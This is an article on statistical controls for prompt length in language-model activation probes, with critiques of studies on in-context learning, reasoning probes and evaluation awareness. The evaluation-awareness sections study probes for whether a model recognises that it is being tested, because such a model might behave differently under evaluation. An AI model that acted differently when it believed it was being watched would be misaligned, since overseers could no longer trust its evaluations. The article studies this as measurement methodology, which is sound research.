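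A direct distance depends on which random text the experimenter chose, so the experimenter also needs to measure how far apart two unrelated random texts are. This takes one more run. Suppose the examples are 0.36 from one random text. If two random texts are typically 0.05 apart, the examples have a clear effect beyond that of arbitrary text. If they are typically 0.33 apart, most of the 0.36 could come from the choice of random text.

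Dividing by the distance between random texts also helps when comparing models. The large component that hidden states share makes every cosine distance smaller. Adding a fourth coordinate of 3 to each of the three states in the first example above leaves the differences between them unchanged, but it reduces both shifts from 0.2 to 0.02 and the direct distance from 0.36 to 0.036. Of the 11 transformers, Gemma 3 12B has the smallest shift with examples, but this may reflect the very large components in Gemma activations, mentioned earlier, more than how the model processes examples. The ratio of two distances is less sensitive to this, because a shared component shrinks both by about the same factor.

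*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) uses a similar baseline for the model's output. The study gave small base models lists of labelled sentences and measured the margin, which is the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the other label. It then replaced the sentence in one example without changing the length of the prompt or any label. With a sentence from the other class, the margin fell by 2.87 in a test with six examples, which cut the odds of the correct label by a factor of about 18. With a different sentence from the same class, the margin rose by only 0.08. The drop therefore came from the sentence's class and not from the new wording. Both comparisons use prompts of equal length, so no length effect has to be subtracted.

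### Hiding the examples from the final token

To test whether the examples reduce Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy, Ovcharov also set the final token's attention to them to zero in every head at every layer, leaving all tokens in their original positions. Accuracy on the news items rose from 55.9% to 59.3%, compared with 58.3% without examples. Ovcharov concludes that the examples' content lowers accuracy while their length raises it.

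These percentages correspond to 114, 121 and 119 correct items out of 204, so the masked run gained 7 items over the run with examples and 2 over the run without. The preprint gives no significance test for either gain. Under McNemar's test, which uses only the items that changed between right and wrong, the gain of 7 would be significant at p < 0.05 only if no more than nine items changed. A net gain of 2 could not be significant however many items changed, so the claim that length helps has no statistical support.

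The mask also doesn't force the model to rely on the input text and system prompt alone, contrary to what the preprint says, because it blocks only the final token from attending to the examples. The tokens of the news item come after the examples and can still attend to them, and the final token can attend to the news item. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026) describes the same indirect route in vision-language models. When the question came last in the prompt, hiding it from the final token lowered accuracy only from 58.8% to 53.2%. The paper says accuracy didn't fall further because other tokens had attended to the question and passed its content on.

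Worked examples affect the tokens after them. *Take Off the Training Wheels Progressive In-Context Learning for Effective Alignment* (2025) compared a model's predictions at each token of a question with and without examples. The predictions differed most at the question's first tokens and less at later ones. *Contextualize-then-Aggregate* (Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues, 2025) found that the lower layers of Gemma-2 2B first move information between examples, and the higher layers then gather it to predict the answer.

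In *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used almost the opposite mask, which let the last token attend to everything but stopped the examples and the question from attending to one another. The sum of certain attention heads' outputs at the last token, which represents the task, was still close to a weighted sum of contributions from the individual examples. The direct route from the examples to the last token can therefore carry much of the task information by itself. Gao and Gao attribute about 60% of the effect of switching classes to heads that attend from the last token to the examples' labels. Ovcharov's mask probably removes much, but not all, of the examples' influence.

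A stricter mask would hide the examples from every later token. *Back to the Question* (2026) compares such masks for distracting images, blocking attention to the images from the last prompt position, from all the text, or from every token outside the images. If Llama were equally accurate whether the examples were hidden from only the final token or from all later tokens, the indirect route through intermediate tokens would matter little to the result.

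Even the stricter mask could not show whether the harm comes from the examples' content or their length, because masking hides the content and also stops the examples from competing for attention. If a few hundred tokens of any text would draw Llama's attention away from the news item, hiding them would help in the same way. The preprint could have tested this by measuring accuracy with random text in place of the examples, but it reports only the hidden states for that condition. An accuracy of about 56% would favor length or competition as the explanation, while about 58% would favor the examples' content. With 204 items, the two results would be hard to tell apart, since each accuracy has a standard error of about 3.4 points.

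The large shift with random text, 0.252, does not answer this question, because a change in the state need not change the output. In Liu's experiment, random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence left Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy between 0.96 and 1.00, even at 32,000 tokens. When the same filler kept its positions but was masked from all later tokens, accuracy at 32,000 tokens fell to 0.48–0.54. At 8,000 tokens, accuracy with masked random numbers was still 0.93, so masking may do little harm in prompts of ordinary length. Even so, these results give reason to doubt Ovcharov's explanation of the two extra items, that empty positions are useful to a model.

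### Shuffled and wrong-label examples

Random text differs from worked examples in more than length, so Ovcharov proposes two further controls, shuffled examples and examples with wrong labels. The preprint doesn't define them in detail. The table lists some possible versions, any of which can replace random text in the direct distance.

| Text in place of the examples | What it keeps | What a difference from the real examples suggests |
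|---|---|---|
| Random text | Length | Any property of the examples, including their format |
| Examples with the words of each sentence shuffled | Length, words, labels, format | The model uses word order or what the sentences state |
| Examples with labels reassigned at random | Length, sentences, labels, format | The model uses the link between sentence and label |
| Examples with two labels swapped throughout | Length, sentences, format | The model uses which label belongs to which class |

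The format matters because models can recognise a list of labelled examples before they use any particular one. In Qwen3-4B, Gao and Gao found that a signal for whether any label has appeared twice helps switch on the heads that look up the answer. The model gave the correct label about 20% of the time with one example per class, 60% to 80% with two, and 96% with six. Random text contains no repeated labels, so it would probably leave these heads mostly inactive. Content delta would then include the effect of recognising the task format as well as the effect of what the examples teach.

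Randomly reassigning the labels among the examples removes the link between sentence and label, although with seven topics about one label in seven will still be correct by chance. Swapping two labels throughout the prompt instead teaches the model the opposite rule. When Gao and Gao did this with two invented labels, the margin changed by −7.18 in Qwen3-4B and by −4.92 in Llama-3.2-3B, and the models switched to the other answer. A large distance between the real examples and the swapped ones therefore shows that the model distinguishes the two rules. Comparing the real examples with the randomly reassigned ones measures how much the model gains from having a rule at all. Reassignment also keeps the prompt's length almost exactly the same, since it only moves the existing labels.

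## Matching length across datasets and varying content separately

Experimenters who write their own prompts can pad the shorter one with filler. With existing datasets, padding would mean altering hundreds of published items, so experimenters usually select items so that the two sets match in length, or rewrite each item so that it exists in both conditions.

*Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026), a single-author preprint, shows why length needs to be controlled. Nabi tested whether the hidden state of Qwen3-0.6B at the last prompt token distinguishes reasoning problems from factual questions. Nabi first compared MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, with PopQA, a set of short factual questions. A classifier that used only the number of tokens separated the two datasets with an AUROC of 0.994, so a probe could have succeeded without detecting anything about reasoning.

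### Pairing items and matching histograms

The strictest selection method pairs each item with one from the other set of the same or nearly the same token count. When Nabi tried this, only 20 examples remained. The model's hidden states have 1,024 components, and in that many dimensions a linear probe can almost always separate 20 points perfectly, whatever their labels. Only the probe's performance on new items would be informative, and five-fold cross-validation would test it on only four items at a time.

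Histogram matching is less strict. The experimenter divides the length scale into bins and draws equally many items from both sets in each bin. If bin k contains aₖ items from one set and bₖ from the other, the largest possible sample from each set is the sum of min(aₖ, bₖ) over the bins. An invented example:

| Length in tokens | Set A | Set B | Kept from each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 | 50 | 600 | 50 |
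| 50–99 | 150 | 300 | 150 |
| 100–149 | 400 | 80 | 80 |
| 150 or more | 400 | 20 | 20 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 | 300 |

Matching discards 70% of the items and makes both sets less typical. The share of items with at least 100 tokens was 80% in A and 10% in B before matching, and is 33% in both afterwards. The experimenter could instead keep all of A and sample B to match its lengths, but B would have to be 20 times as large to supply 400 items in the top bin.

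Nabi added two larger datasets, removed duplicates to leave 97,477 items, and matched items by length in 10-token bins. The final sample had 200 items per class, a round number that may be a chosen cap rather than the most that matching allowed. The AUROC from length alone fell to 0.66, still above chance because lengths can differ within a bin. For example, a maths problem of 39 tokens and a trivia question of 31 tokens both fall in the 30–39 bin.

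That figure also indicates how narrow the sample is. If the bin counts agree exactly, length is uninformative about any two items from different bins, so

AUROC ≤ 0.5 + S/2,

where S is the chance that a random item from each class fall in the same bin. An AUROC of 0.66 needs an S of at least 0.33, as when all the items are spread evenly over three bins, a range of only 30 tokens. The survivors are probably the shortest maths problems and some unusually long trivia questions, since that is where the datasets overlap. A result for them may not hold for ordinary maths problems.

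The two groups of tasks still differed in vocabulary after length matching. A classifier that used only word frequencies had an AUROC of 0.991 on the matched set, compared with 1.000 for the probe. Nabi therefore claims only that the hidden states separate these two groups, not that they contain a general direction for reasoning.

Researchers should match the length of the text before the position where they read activations. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) compares sentences in which a model mentions being tested with other sentences from its reasoning, matched in length and format, but it records the activations at the token just before each sentence. Because attention is causal, the sentence's length can't affect those activations unless the model is already planning how long the sentence will be. Controlling for input length would require matching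 the amount of text before each sentence.

### Rewriting the same item

Rewriting an item for the other condition discards nothing and keeps the topic the same. However, the rewriter, whether a person or a model, may leave traces that a probe can detect, and careful rewriting by hand tends to produce small datasets. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) built a direction for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, from only 16 pairs of prompts taken from earlier work. In their example, one prompt contains "You are talking to a real user:" and the other "You are talking to an AI evaluator:". Both phrases have seven words, though a tokenizer may split "evaluator" into more than one token.

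At the best layer, the direction separated real user requests from honesty benchmark items with an AUROC above 0.7 in all six models tested. However, the test items came from two existing datasets, which can differ in length, format and topic. Carefully matching the 16 training pairs does not remove these differences from the test.

### A study of evaluation awareness with matched lengths

Researchers study evaluation awareness because a model that recognises it is being tested might behave differently than in ordinary use. A common method is to train a probe to distinguish benchmark questions from real user requests. But benchmark questions often have a recognisable layout, such as a question followed by four lettered options. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) tested whether the probe detects the model's recognition of a test or just the layout, using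 the last-token activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

The design crosses the purpose of a prompt with its format, which gives four cells:

| Format | Evaluation | Deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Questions from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K | User requests rewritten as benchmark questions |
| Casual | First turns from MuTual, a dialogue benchmark | User requests from ShareGPT, a collection of chats |

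The benchmark questions had a median length of 248 characters, compared with 113 for the user requests. Devbunova divided the benchmark lengths into 30 percentile bins and drew the same number of user requests for each bin, leaving 1,076 items in each set. Each bin therefore contains about 36 benchmark questions, and can cover a wide range of lengths where long questions are rare. The selected requests are typically about twice as long as ordinary user requests.

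Devbunova compared a standard probe, trained on only two cells (benchmark evaluation and casual deployment), with a probe trained on all four. The table gives the percentage of prompts that each probe labelled as evaluation at layer 24.

| Training data | Benchmark evaluation | Casual evaluation | Benchmark deployment | Casual deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two cells | 98.8 | 0.0 | 94.5 | 0.0 |
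| All four cells | 98.5 | 100.0 | 7.2 | 0.0 |

For the standard probe, changing the format from casual to benchmark raises the percentage by 98.8 points for evaluation prompts and 94.5 points for deployment prompts. Changing the purpose within one format changes it by only 4.3 points for benchmark prompts and not at all for casual ones. The probe had learned to recognise the format, and matching the lengths could not prevent this because every evaluation prompt in the training data still had a benchmark format and every deployment prompt a casual one. The results were almost the same at the other layers reported, from 8 to 31.

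The standard probe doesn't seem to rely on the tone of the prompts. When Devbunova had user requests rewritten in a formal, academic style without a benchmark layout, the probe labelled almost none of them as evaluation.

### Remaining differences in length and source

Length could still have contributed, since Devbunova matched only the two cells used to train the standard probe. The rewritten requests are slightly longer than the benchmark questions, and the casual evaluation prompts are shorter, so a probe that treated long prompts as evaluation would err in the same direction in both cells. A probe is unlikely to learn this from training sets with equal lengths, but Devbunova matched characters rather than tokens, and numbers and symbols often take more tokens per character than ordinary prose. A prompt of 248 characters has 62 tokens at four characters per token and about 83 at three.

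One check counts against length as the main explanation. Some of the rewritten requests accidentally included an answer. Removing these answers should have shortened the prompts, yet the share labelled as evaluation rose from 55–70% to 94–95%. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the removal probably also changed the endings of many prompts, where the probe reads them.

The success of the probe trained on all four cells is harder to interpret. Devbunova concludes that it learned the difference between evaluation and deployment. But all the casual evaluation prompts come from MuTual and contain only the first turn of each dialogue, which is why Devbunova describes them as only an approximation of the original task. An opening line gives little sign of a test, so a probe that labels 100% of these lines as evaluation may be recognising MuTual. All the deployment prompts come from ShareGPT,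 directly or after rewriting, and learning to identify them by that origin would be enough to produce the results in the second row of the table.

Activations carry enough information to identify a prompt's source dataset. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, a workshop paper on detecting malicious prompts, Fomin (2026) trained a classifier on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to identify which of 18 datasets a prompt came from. It was right about 89% of the time. A probe for malicious prompts had an AUC of 0.996 when its training and test items came from the same datasets, but 0.912 when it was tested on a whole dataset left out of training.

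The same test would help here, with training on the four cells as before and testing on conversational evaluation prompts from a source other than MuTual. Each request and its rewritten version should also stay in the same set, training or test, because both are labeled "deployment" and share much of their content. Devbunova describes only a standard 80/20 split.

### Crossing two contents with two lengths

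The same layout can separate the effects of content and length. Using two lengths above zero gives a complete grid, which a comparison with no added text can't provide because it has no added content to vary.

Suppose an experimenter puts a notice before each of 50 questions. The notice says either that the model is being tested or that a customer is waiting for the answer. Each version has a 20-token form and a 60-token form. The table gives invented mean scores from a linear probe applied at the last prompt token.

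| Notice | 20 tokens | 60 tokens | Length effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | 2.0 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| Customer | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Content effect | 1.0 | 2.0 | |

Writing T for the test notice and C for the customer notice, with the length as an index, the three quantities are:

average content effect = ½ × [(T₂₀ − C₂₀) + (T₆₀ − C₆₀)] = 1.5

average length effect = ½ × [(T₆₀ − T₂₀) + (C₆₀ − C₂₀)] = 1.0

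interaction = (T₆₀ − C₆₀) − (T₂₀ − C₂₀) = 1.0

The interaction is the amount by which the content effect changes with length. Here the content effect is twice as large at 60 tokens as at 20, so the average of 1.5 is wrong for both lengths, and the experimenter should report the effect at each length. An uncontrolled comparison of the long test notice with the short customer notice would give 3.5 − 1.0 = 2.5. This difference always equals the sum of the average content and length effects, so 40% of the apparent effect of the test notice would come from length. The same formulas apply to each component of an activation vector.

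Averages can hide an interaction completely. *Investigating the Influence of Prompt and Response Languages on LLM Content Generation* (2026) reports how many words models wrote when the prompt and the response were each in English or Norwegian:

| Prompt | English response | Norwegian response |
|---|---|---|
| English | 427.8 | 203.8 |
| Norwegian | 268.2 | 344.6 |

An English prompt adds 159.6 words to English responses and removes 140.8 from Norwegian ones. These effects nearly cancel, so the average increase of 9.4 words (calculated from these means) makes the prompt's language look unimportant. The paper's regression gives the "main effect" of a Norwegian prompt as −159.7 words, which is its effect on English responses, not an average over both languages. Regression software often reports effects this way when a model includes an interaction, so the experimenter should check the output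 against the four cell means.

The interaction is also harder to measure than the averages. If each cell has n independent items whose scores have a standard deviation of s, the standard error is s/√n for either average effect and 2s/√n for the interaction. With 50 items per cell and a standard deviation of 2, these are 0.28 and 0.57. The average content effect of 1.5 would then be clear, but the interaction of 1.0 would be less than two standard errors from zero. Using the same questions in all four cells usually helps, because the experimenter can then calculate each effect separately for every question, which cancels differences between the questions.

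The scores should be raw probe scores, because converting them to probabilities can create an interaction. If content and length each add 2 to a raw score that starts at −4, the four scores are −4, −2, −2 and 0, and the interaction is 0. The corresponding probabilities are 0.02, 0.12, 0.12 and 0.50, which give an interaction of 0.28.

### Writing long and short versions

It is difficult to make a text longer without changing its meaning at all. *Psychologically-Inspired Causal Prompts* (Lyu, Jin and colleagues, 2023) is an early example of varying length and content separately, although it measured accuracy rather than activations. Its prompts described a restaurant review in three ways, for example as written before or after the reviewer chose a rating, and each description had a short and a long version. Accuracy tended to be higher with the short versions.

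The long versions have 12 to 14 more words than the short ones (counted from the printed prompts), and Lyu and colleagues consider them equal in meaning. But all three long versions, and none of the short ones, state that ratings run from 1 to 5 stars. The effect of this information largely cancels when the experimenter compares the long versions with one another. It doesn't cancel when the experimenter compares long with short, so the length effect includes the effect of stating the scale. The experimenter could instead make the long versions by adding the same neutral sentences to both contents, but the length effect would then depend on those sentences.

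### Different wordings of the same content

Even when lengths are equal, a cell mean depends on the words chosen to express the content. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026), a single-author preprint, measured the size of this effect for evaluation awareness. Noël wrote six notices announcing an evaluation and six describing ordinary use, and combined them into 36 pairs. Every notice came with the same task texts, byte for byte. Each pair gives a direction, which is the difference in mean activations between its two notices.

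Two directions built from the same pair of notices on separate halves of the tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, while directions from different pairs averaged 0.37. Reading the last token instead of averaging over the prompt gave 0.35 for different pairs, so the result doesn't depend on how much of the prompt average the notices make up.

Noël then used each direction to separate 400 other prompts into testing and deployment, and scored the direction by how far its AUROC was from 0.5 at the best layer. Across four Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, the correlation between this score and the logarithm of model size ranged from −0.99 to +0.94, depending on the pair of notices. It was positive for 21 pairs and negative for 15. Two earlier studies had disagreed about whether the score rises or falls with model size, and both results lie within this range.

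Correlations across only four models can easily be extreme, and for the pair with a correlation of +0.94, the score rose only from 0.170 to 0.217. However, when Noël split the 400 prompts into halves, the trends for the 36 pairs in one half correlated at 0.78 with those in the other, so the trends depend largely on the wording rather than on the test prompts. The test prompts also have a format problem, since counts of individual words alone separate the two classes with an AUROC of 0.993, compared with 0.595 for length.

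The preprint doesn't say that the notices have equal lengths. The four it prints in full have between 57 and 70 words, by a count of the text. One 57-word evaluation notice appears in three of the pairs:

| Words in the deployment notice | Correlation with model size |
|---|---|
| 58 | −0.02 |
| 63 | +0.94 |
| 70 | −0.82 |

The correlation doesn't rise or fall steadily with the difference in length, so length is not an obvious explanation. But the 70-word notice gave a zero or negative correlation with all six evaluation notices, and its length may be part of the reason. The study is evidence that wording matters when lengths are similar, but it doesn't establish this for texts of exactly equal length.

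More test prompts would not solve the problem, because the models' ranking changes with the wording. Noël estimates that a reliable ranking would need about nine pairs of notices, if the models differ as much as their published scores suggest.

In the four-cell design, the experimenter should therefore write several notices for each cell and treat them as a sample. Suppose each cell has six independent wordings, whose mean scores have a standard deviation of 1.5. The standard error of the average content effect is then at least 1.5/√6 = 0.61, however many questions follow each notice. An effect of 1.5 is about 2.4 standard errors from zero, compared with more than 5 in the calculation from 50 questions alone. With one wording per cell, the standard error would be 1.5, as large as the effect, and the experimenter could not estimate that error from the data.

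## Removing length from the measurements statistically

An experimenter who already has activations from prompts of unequal length can try to remove the length effect by calculation. This avoids discarding items, as matching does, and needs no new prompts or further runs of the model, as crossing content with length would. But it works only if each label has both short and long prompts. Otherwise, the calculation can remove the effect under study along with the length effect, and the output won't show that this has happened.

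### Predicting the label from length alone

Before removing anything, the experimenter should find out how well length predicts the label by itself. The steps are:

1. Count the tokens in each prompt up to the read position.
2. Split the items into the same training and test sets as for the activation probe.
3. Train a classifier on the training items with the token count as its only input.
4. Compute its AUC on the test items.

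*Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (Di Cicco, 2026), a single-author preprint, compares a prompt-length baseline with a probe that predicts whether a model's code will work before the model has written any. Qwen3-4B passed the tests on 40% of 444 programming tasks at the first attempt. A linear probe on the hidden state at the last prompt token had an AUC of 0.881, compared with 0.657 for logistic regression on prompt length. Logistic regression can only use a rule such as "longer prompts fail more often", so Di Cicco also tried three models that can learn curved relationships. Their AUCs were between 0.642 and 0.657.

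A probe that clearly beats the best length-only classifier on the same items must use something besides length, because no score computed from length alone can rank those items better than that classifier does. But this comparison doesn't show how much of the 0.881 comes from length, since the probe may use both length and other information.

Adding the token count to the probe's inputs doesn't control for length, although this is a common way to control for a variable in ordinary regression. Snoek, Miletić and Scholte (2018) explain why in *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data*. In regression, an added variable changes the interpretation of the other variables' coefficients. But a probe is judged by its accuracy, which another useful input can only raise.

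### Residualising and projecting

Residualising removes from each component of the activation vector whatever a straight line in length can predict:

1. On the training items, fit x = a + b × length by least squares, where x is one component. The slope b is Cov(x, length) / Var(length).
2. For every item, in training and test sets alike, subtract a + b × its length from x.
3. Repeat for all components, then train the probe on the training residuals and test it on the test residuals.

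Di Cicco did this for all 2,560 components and refitted the lines in each of 50 random splits. The probe's AUC fell from 0.881 to 0.842. According to a blog post by EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, residualising is the smallest change to the activations, in mean squared distance, that leaves no component correlated with length.

Projection removes one direction from the activation space. The experimenter finds a direction v associated with text length, scales it to unit norm, and replaces each activation x with x − (v·x)v. Unlike residualising, projection can be applied to a new item without knowing its length.

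The direction v should be the vector of covariances between each component of the activations and length. *LEACE* (2023) proves that a projection leaves the activations uncorrelated with length only if it removes this vector, and gives a formula for the projection that does so while changing the activations as little as possible. The weight vector of a linear probe trained to predict length is generally the wrong choice for v. Suppose one component is length plus noise and another is the same noise alone, with length and noise having equal variance. A probe predicts length perfectly by subtracting the second component from the first, so its weights are (1, −1). Removing that direction leaves the sum of the two components, which is length plus twice the noise and still correlates with length at 0.45. The covariance vector points along the first component, and removing it leaves only noise.

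### Fitting the removal on training data only

If the experimenter fits the slopes on all items before splitting them, the test items influence the training data, and the probe can score below chance. In the extreme case, length and label coincide, so removing length from 100 items also makes the difference between the label means exactly zero over those 100. If the 80 training items happen to have a difference of +0.1, the 20 test items must have a difference of −0.4 for the overall difference to be zero. The probe then learns a chance difference from the training set that is reversed in the test set.

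Snoek and colleagues predicted gender from 217 brain scans after removing the effect of brain size. Accuracy was significantly below chance in some cases when they fitted the removal on the whole dataset, and became plausible when they refitted it on each training set. *Confound Removal and Normalization in Practice*, which predicted sex from a different kind of brain scan, also found that refitting gave accuracy estimates closer to those on new data. Results were mixed when the new data differed in the confounder, so slopes fitted on prompts of 50 to 100 tokens may not work for prompts of 1,000. In *Family lexicon*, a brain-imaging study of familiar names, the confounder was length itself. The researchers couldn't match the names of participants' friends and relatives for length, so they regressed name length out of the brain data, refitting the regression in every split.

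### How much of the content effect disappears

Residualising also removes part of the content effect whenever length and label are correlated. Suppose one activation component is

x = δ × label + γ × length + noise,

where the label is 0 or 1 and the noise is unrelated to both label and length. The content effect is δ, the difference between the labels at equal length. If D is the difference in mean length between the labels, the raw difference between their mean activations is δ + γD. A regression on length alone has the slope

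b = γ + δ × Cov(label, length) / Var(length),

which is too large if δ and the covariance are positive, because it includes part of the label's effect. Since D equals Cov(label, length) / Var(label), subtracting bD from the raw difference leaves

δ − δ × Cov(label, length)² / [Var(label) × Var(length)] = δ(1 − r²),

where r is the correlation between length and label. The content effect keeps 64% of its size at r = 0.6 and 19% at r = 0.9. At r = 1 nothing remains, however large the effect was.

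In a small invented dataset, regressing out length also removes part of a difference that doesn't depend on length. There are 50 prompts with label A and 50 with label B. Of the A prompts, 40 have 60 tokens and 10 have 20 tokens. The B counts are reversed, so label and length have a correlation of r = 0.6. The activation is 1 for every A prompt and 0 for every B prompt. Long prompts therefore have a mean activation of 0.8 and short ones 0.2, so regressing activation on length gives a slope of 0.6 per 40 tokens, although length has no effect. The A prompts are 24 tokens longer on average, so the length correction subtracts 0.36 from the original difference of 1, leaving 0.64.

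Estimating the slope within each label avoids the loss. The experimenter regresses the activation on length and label together, then subtracts only the part due to length. The activation is 1 for every prompt in A and 0 for every prompt in B, so the slope within each label is zero and the difference stays at 1. The second row of the table adds a real length effect of 0.01 per token.

| | Raw difference | After regressing on length alone | With the within-label slope |
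|---|---|---|---|
| No length effect | 1.00 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| Activation rises by 0.01 per token | 1.24 | 0.64 | 1.00 |

Using the within-label slope to remove length requires the prompts under the two labels to overlap in length. If all A prompts have 50 to 70 tokens and all B prompts have 10 to 30, the software will still produce a slope, but the result depends on the effect of length staying linear between 30 and 50 tokens, where there are no data.

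Snoek and colleagues decided against a similar method, which fits the regression in one class only, because it doesn't show which source of information the classifier uses. They count as true signal only the variation that is related to the label and unrelated to the confounder. By that standard, variation related to both label and length must be removed, and regressing on length alone is correct. But an experimenter who wants the difference between the labels at equal length should keep that shared variation, which requires removing length with the slope estimated within labels.

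The loss matters more for the size of an effect than for its direction or a probe's accuracy. Under this model, every component of the difference vector shrinks by the same factor, so the vector still points the same way. In the small dataset, the residuals are 0.2 or 0.8 for A and −0.2 or −0.8 for B, so a probe would still separate the labels perfectly.

The AUC of the length-only baseline gives a rough estimate of the loss in advance. If the two labels are equally common and text lengths within each label are normally distributed with equal spread, the share that remains is 2 / (2 + z²), where z is the value below which a standard normal variable falls with probability equal to the AUC.

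| AUC from length alone | Correlation r | Content effect remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.18 | 97% |
| 0.70 | 0.35 | 88% |
| 0.80 | 0.51 | 74% |
| 0.90 | 0.67 | 55% |
| 0.99 | 0.85 | 27% |

Di Cicco's baseline of 0.657 corresponds to an r of about 0.27 after adjusting for the 40% pass rate, so about 93% of the content effect should have remained.

### Nonlinear traces of length

Residuals that are uncorrelated with length can still contain information about it. In the small dataset, guessing a prompt's length from its original activation of 1 or 0 would be right 80% of the time. Its length can be read exactly from the residual, which is 0.2 or −0.8 for long prompts and 0.8 or −0.2 for short ones. A straight-line fit can't use this pattern, but a nonlinear classifier can. EleutherAI warns of this effect, and in its preliminary experiments neural networks trained on residualised data often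 extracted the removed property better than networks trained on the original data. Residualised activations are therefore better suited to linear probes than to nonlinear ones.

Curved length effects also leave traces. If an activation follows the logarithm of length, subtracting a straight line leaves residuals that are systematically higher at middle lengths than at the extremes. Adding log length or a set of length bins to the regression helps with curves the experimenter expects. *LEACE* offers no general solution and conjectures that none is feasible without detailed knowledge of how the data arose.

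A residualised probe that relied only on leftover traces of length, linear or not, couldn't have a higher AUC than the best length-only classifier. Di Cicco's residualised probe scored 0.842, while even the flexible length models reached only 0.657, so leftover length alone can't explain the probe's score. Task difficulty might explain it, because hard problems could have recognisable wording that the probe could use without any estimate of the model's own chances of success.

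### A probe for methodological language

Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, applied projection to a probe that scored well both before and after. They gave models a workplace message thread in which four sources disagree about a number. One source supports its figure with either a plausible description of its methods or technical jargon that doesn't fit the task. The probe is the difference between the mean activations for these two versions at the last prompt token. To test whether it generalizes, they trained it on one of three subjects (venture capital, marketing or public health) and tested it on another.

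The jargon version was shorter in all three subjects, with 379 tokens against 384 in venture capital, 418 against 444 in marketing and 438 against 479 in public health. Length alone had an AUC of 0.81 across the pooled subjects. When the researchers removed a length direction at layer 8 of OLMo 3.1 32B, the probe's mean AUC on new subjects fell from 0.92 to 0.79. They conclude that the activations contain substantial information beyond prompt length.

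The results for individual pairs of subjects support the conclusion, although mostly because of the venture capital data:

| Trained on | Tested on | AUC before removal | AUC after removal | Length alone, test subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venture capital | Marketing | 0.980 | 0.80 | 0.853 |
| Public health | Marketing | 0.975 | 0.79 | 0.853 |
| Venture capital | Public health | 0.925 | 0.72 | 0.939 |
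| Marketing | Public health | 0.958 | 0.77 | 0.939 |
| Marketing | Venture capital | 0.836 | 0.91 | 0.485 |
| Public health | Venture capital | 0.828 | 0.73 | 0.485 |

In marketing and public health, the scores after removal are below what length alone achieves, so leftover traces of length could in principle produce them. In venture capital, length is no better than guessing, yet the probes scored 0.91 and 0.73. They had already scored above 0.8 there before the removal, so the best evidence against length in this study requires no statistical correction at all. (A rule more complicated than "shorter means jargon" might still extract something from length in venture capital.)

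Linear traces of length could well remain in the activations. According to the appendix, the length direction came from a regression of sequence length on the activations. Taken literally, this is the weight vector of a length predictor, and removing it generally leaves some linear traces behind. The researchers could have checked by trying to predict length from the remaining activations. They also state that they fitted a parallel control for jargon density on training data only, but don't say whether they did the same for length.

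The fall from 0.92 to 0.79 doesn't measure how much length contributed, because the projection probably removed some content too, as expected when length and label are correlated. When the probe was trained on public health, its AUC in venture capital fell from 0.828 to 0.73, although length couldn't have helped it there. Removal can also raise the AUC. This happened in venture capital when the probe was trained on marketing, and removing jargon density raised the mean AUC of a similar probe in Qwen 32B from 0.83 to 0.93.

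Length could explain the transfer between subjects because the jargon version is shorter in every subject. AUC depends only on ranking, so a rule that shorter prompts contain jargon would transfer to a new subject as long as the length difference kept the same sign. The appendix's claim that this consistency rules out a simple length confound is therefore wrong. Jargon density is a less plausible explanation, since its difference changes sign between subjects. A classifier trained on density alone had a mean AUC of 0.33 on new subjects.

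### Three types of reasoning from three datasets

*Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) applied the same kind of correction, which reduced a perfect score to chance but would have done so whatever the model represents. The study tested whether Qwen3-14B has distinct internal states for deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning (looking for the best explanation of some observations). Each type had 250 items from a single dataset: LogiQA 2.0 for deductive, ARC-Challenge for inductive and αNLI for abductive. A linear probe at the last input token identified the type with 100% accuracy at layer 32.

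The researchers then used regression to remove the effects of the source dataset, the number of answer options and the length of the model's answer from the activations. Accuracy fell to about 33.5%, with chance at 33.3%. They concluded that format explains the whole separation between the types.

Dataset and reasoning type coincide exactly in this design. When a least-squares regression includes an indicator for each dataset, its residuals average to zero within every dataset, and here that means within every reasoning type. All three types then have the same mean. For a logistic regression with three equally common classes, the gradient of the loss at zero weights, with respect to the weights for class k, is

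(overall mean − mean of class k) / 3.

The gradient at zero weights is zero when the class means are equal. Because the loss is convex, zero weights are then optimal, and the probe gives every item the same prediction, which is right a third of the time. *LEACE* proves the general version. By Jensen's inequality, a linear classifier's average convex loss is at least as high as it would be if every item were replaced by its class mean. When those means are equal, no linear classifier can achieve a lower loss than the best constant prediction.

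The fall to chance was therefore built into the analysis. Sahoo and colleagues used ridge regression, which shrinks the coefficients slightly, so the means are only approximately equal. With a penalty of 1, for example, about 0.4% of the original differences between the types would remain. Cross-validation adds small chance differences between the means in each training set, but these don't help classify the test items.

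The same procedure would give the same result for properties that a model certainly represents. Suppose 250 English prompts come from one dataset and 250 French prompts from another. After regressing out the dataset, a linear probe for language would score about 50%, even though the model can tell English from French. Because this design can't separate reasoning from format, the result for reasoning types doesn't show that format explains everything.

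The paper says in its limitations section that regressing out the source may remove real signal, and suggests regressing out only option count and answer length. This would solve only part of the problem. Every αNLI item has two options and every item in the other two datasets has four, so regressing out option count would still remove the difference between αNLI and the average of the other two. Removing answer length is also questionable. Merzouk and colleagues could predict it from the same token position, so it may be part of how the model prepares for each type of task.

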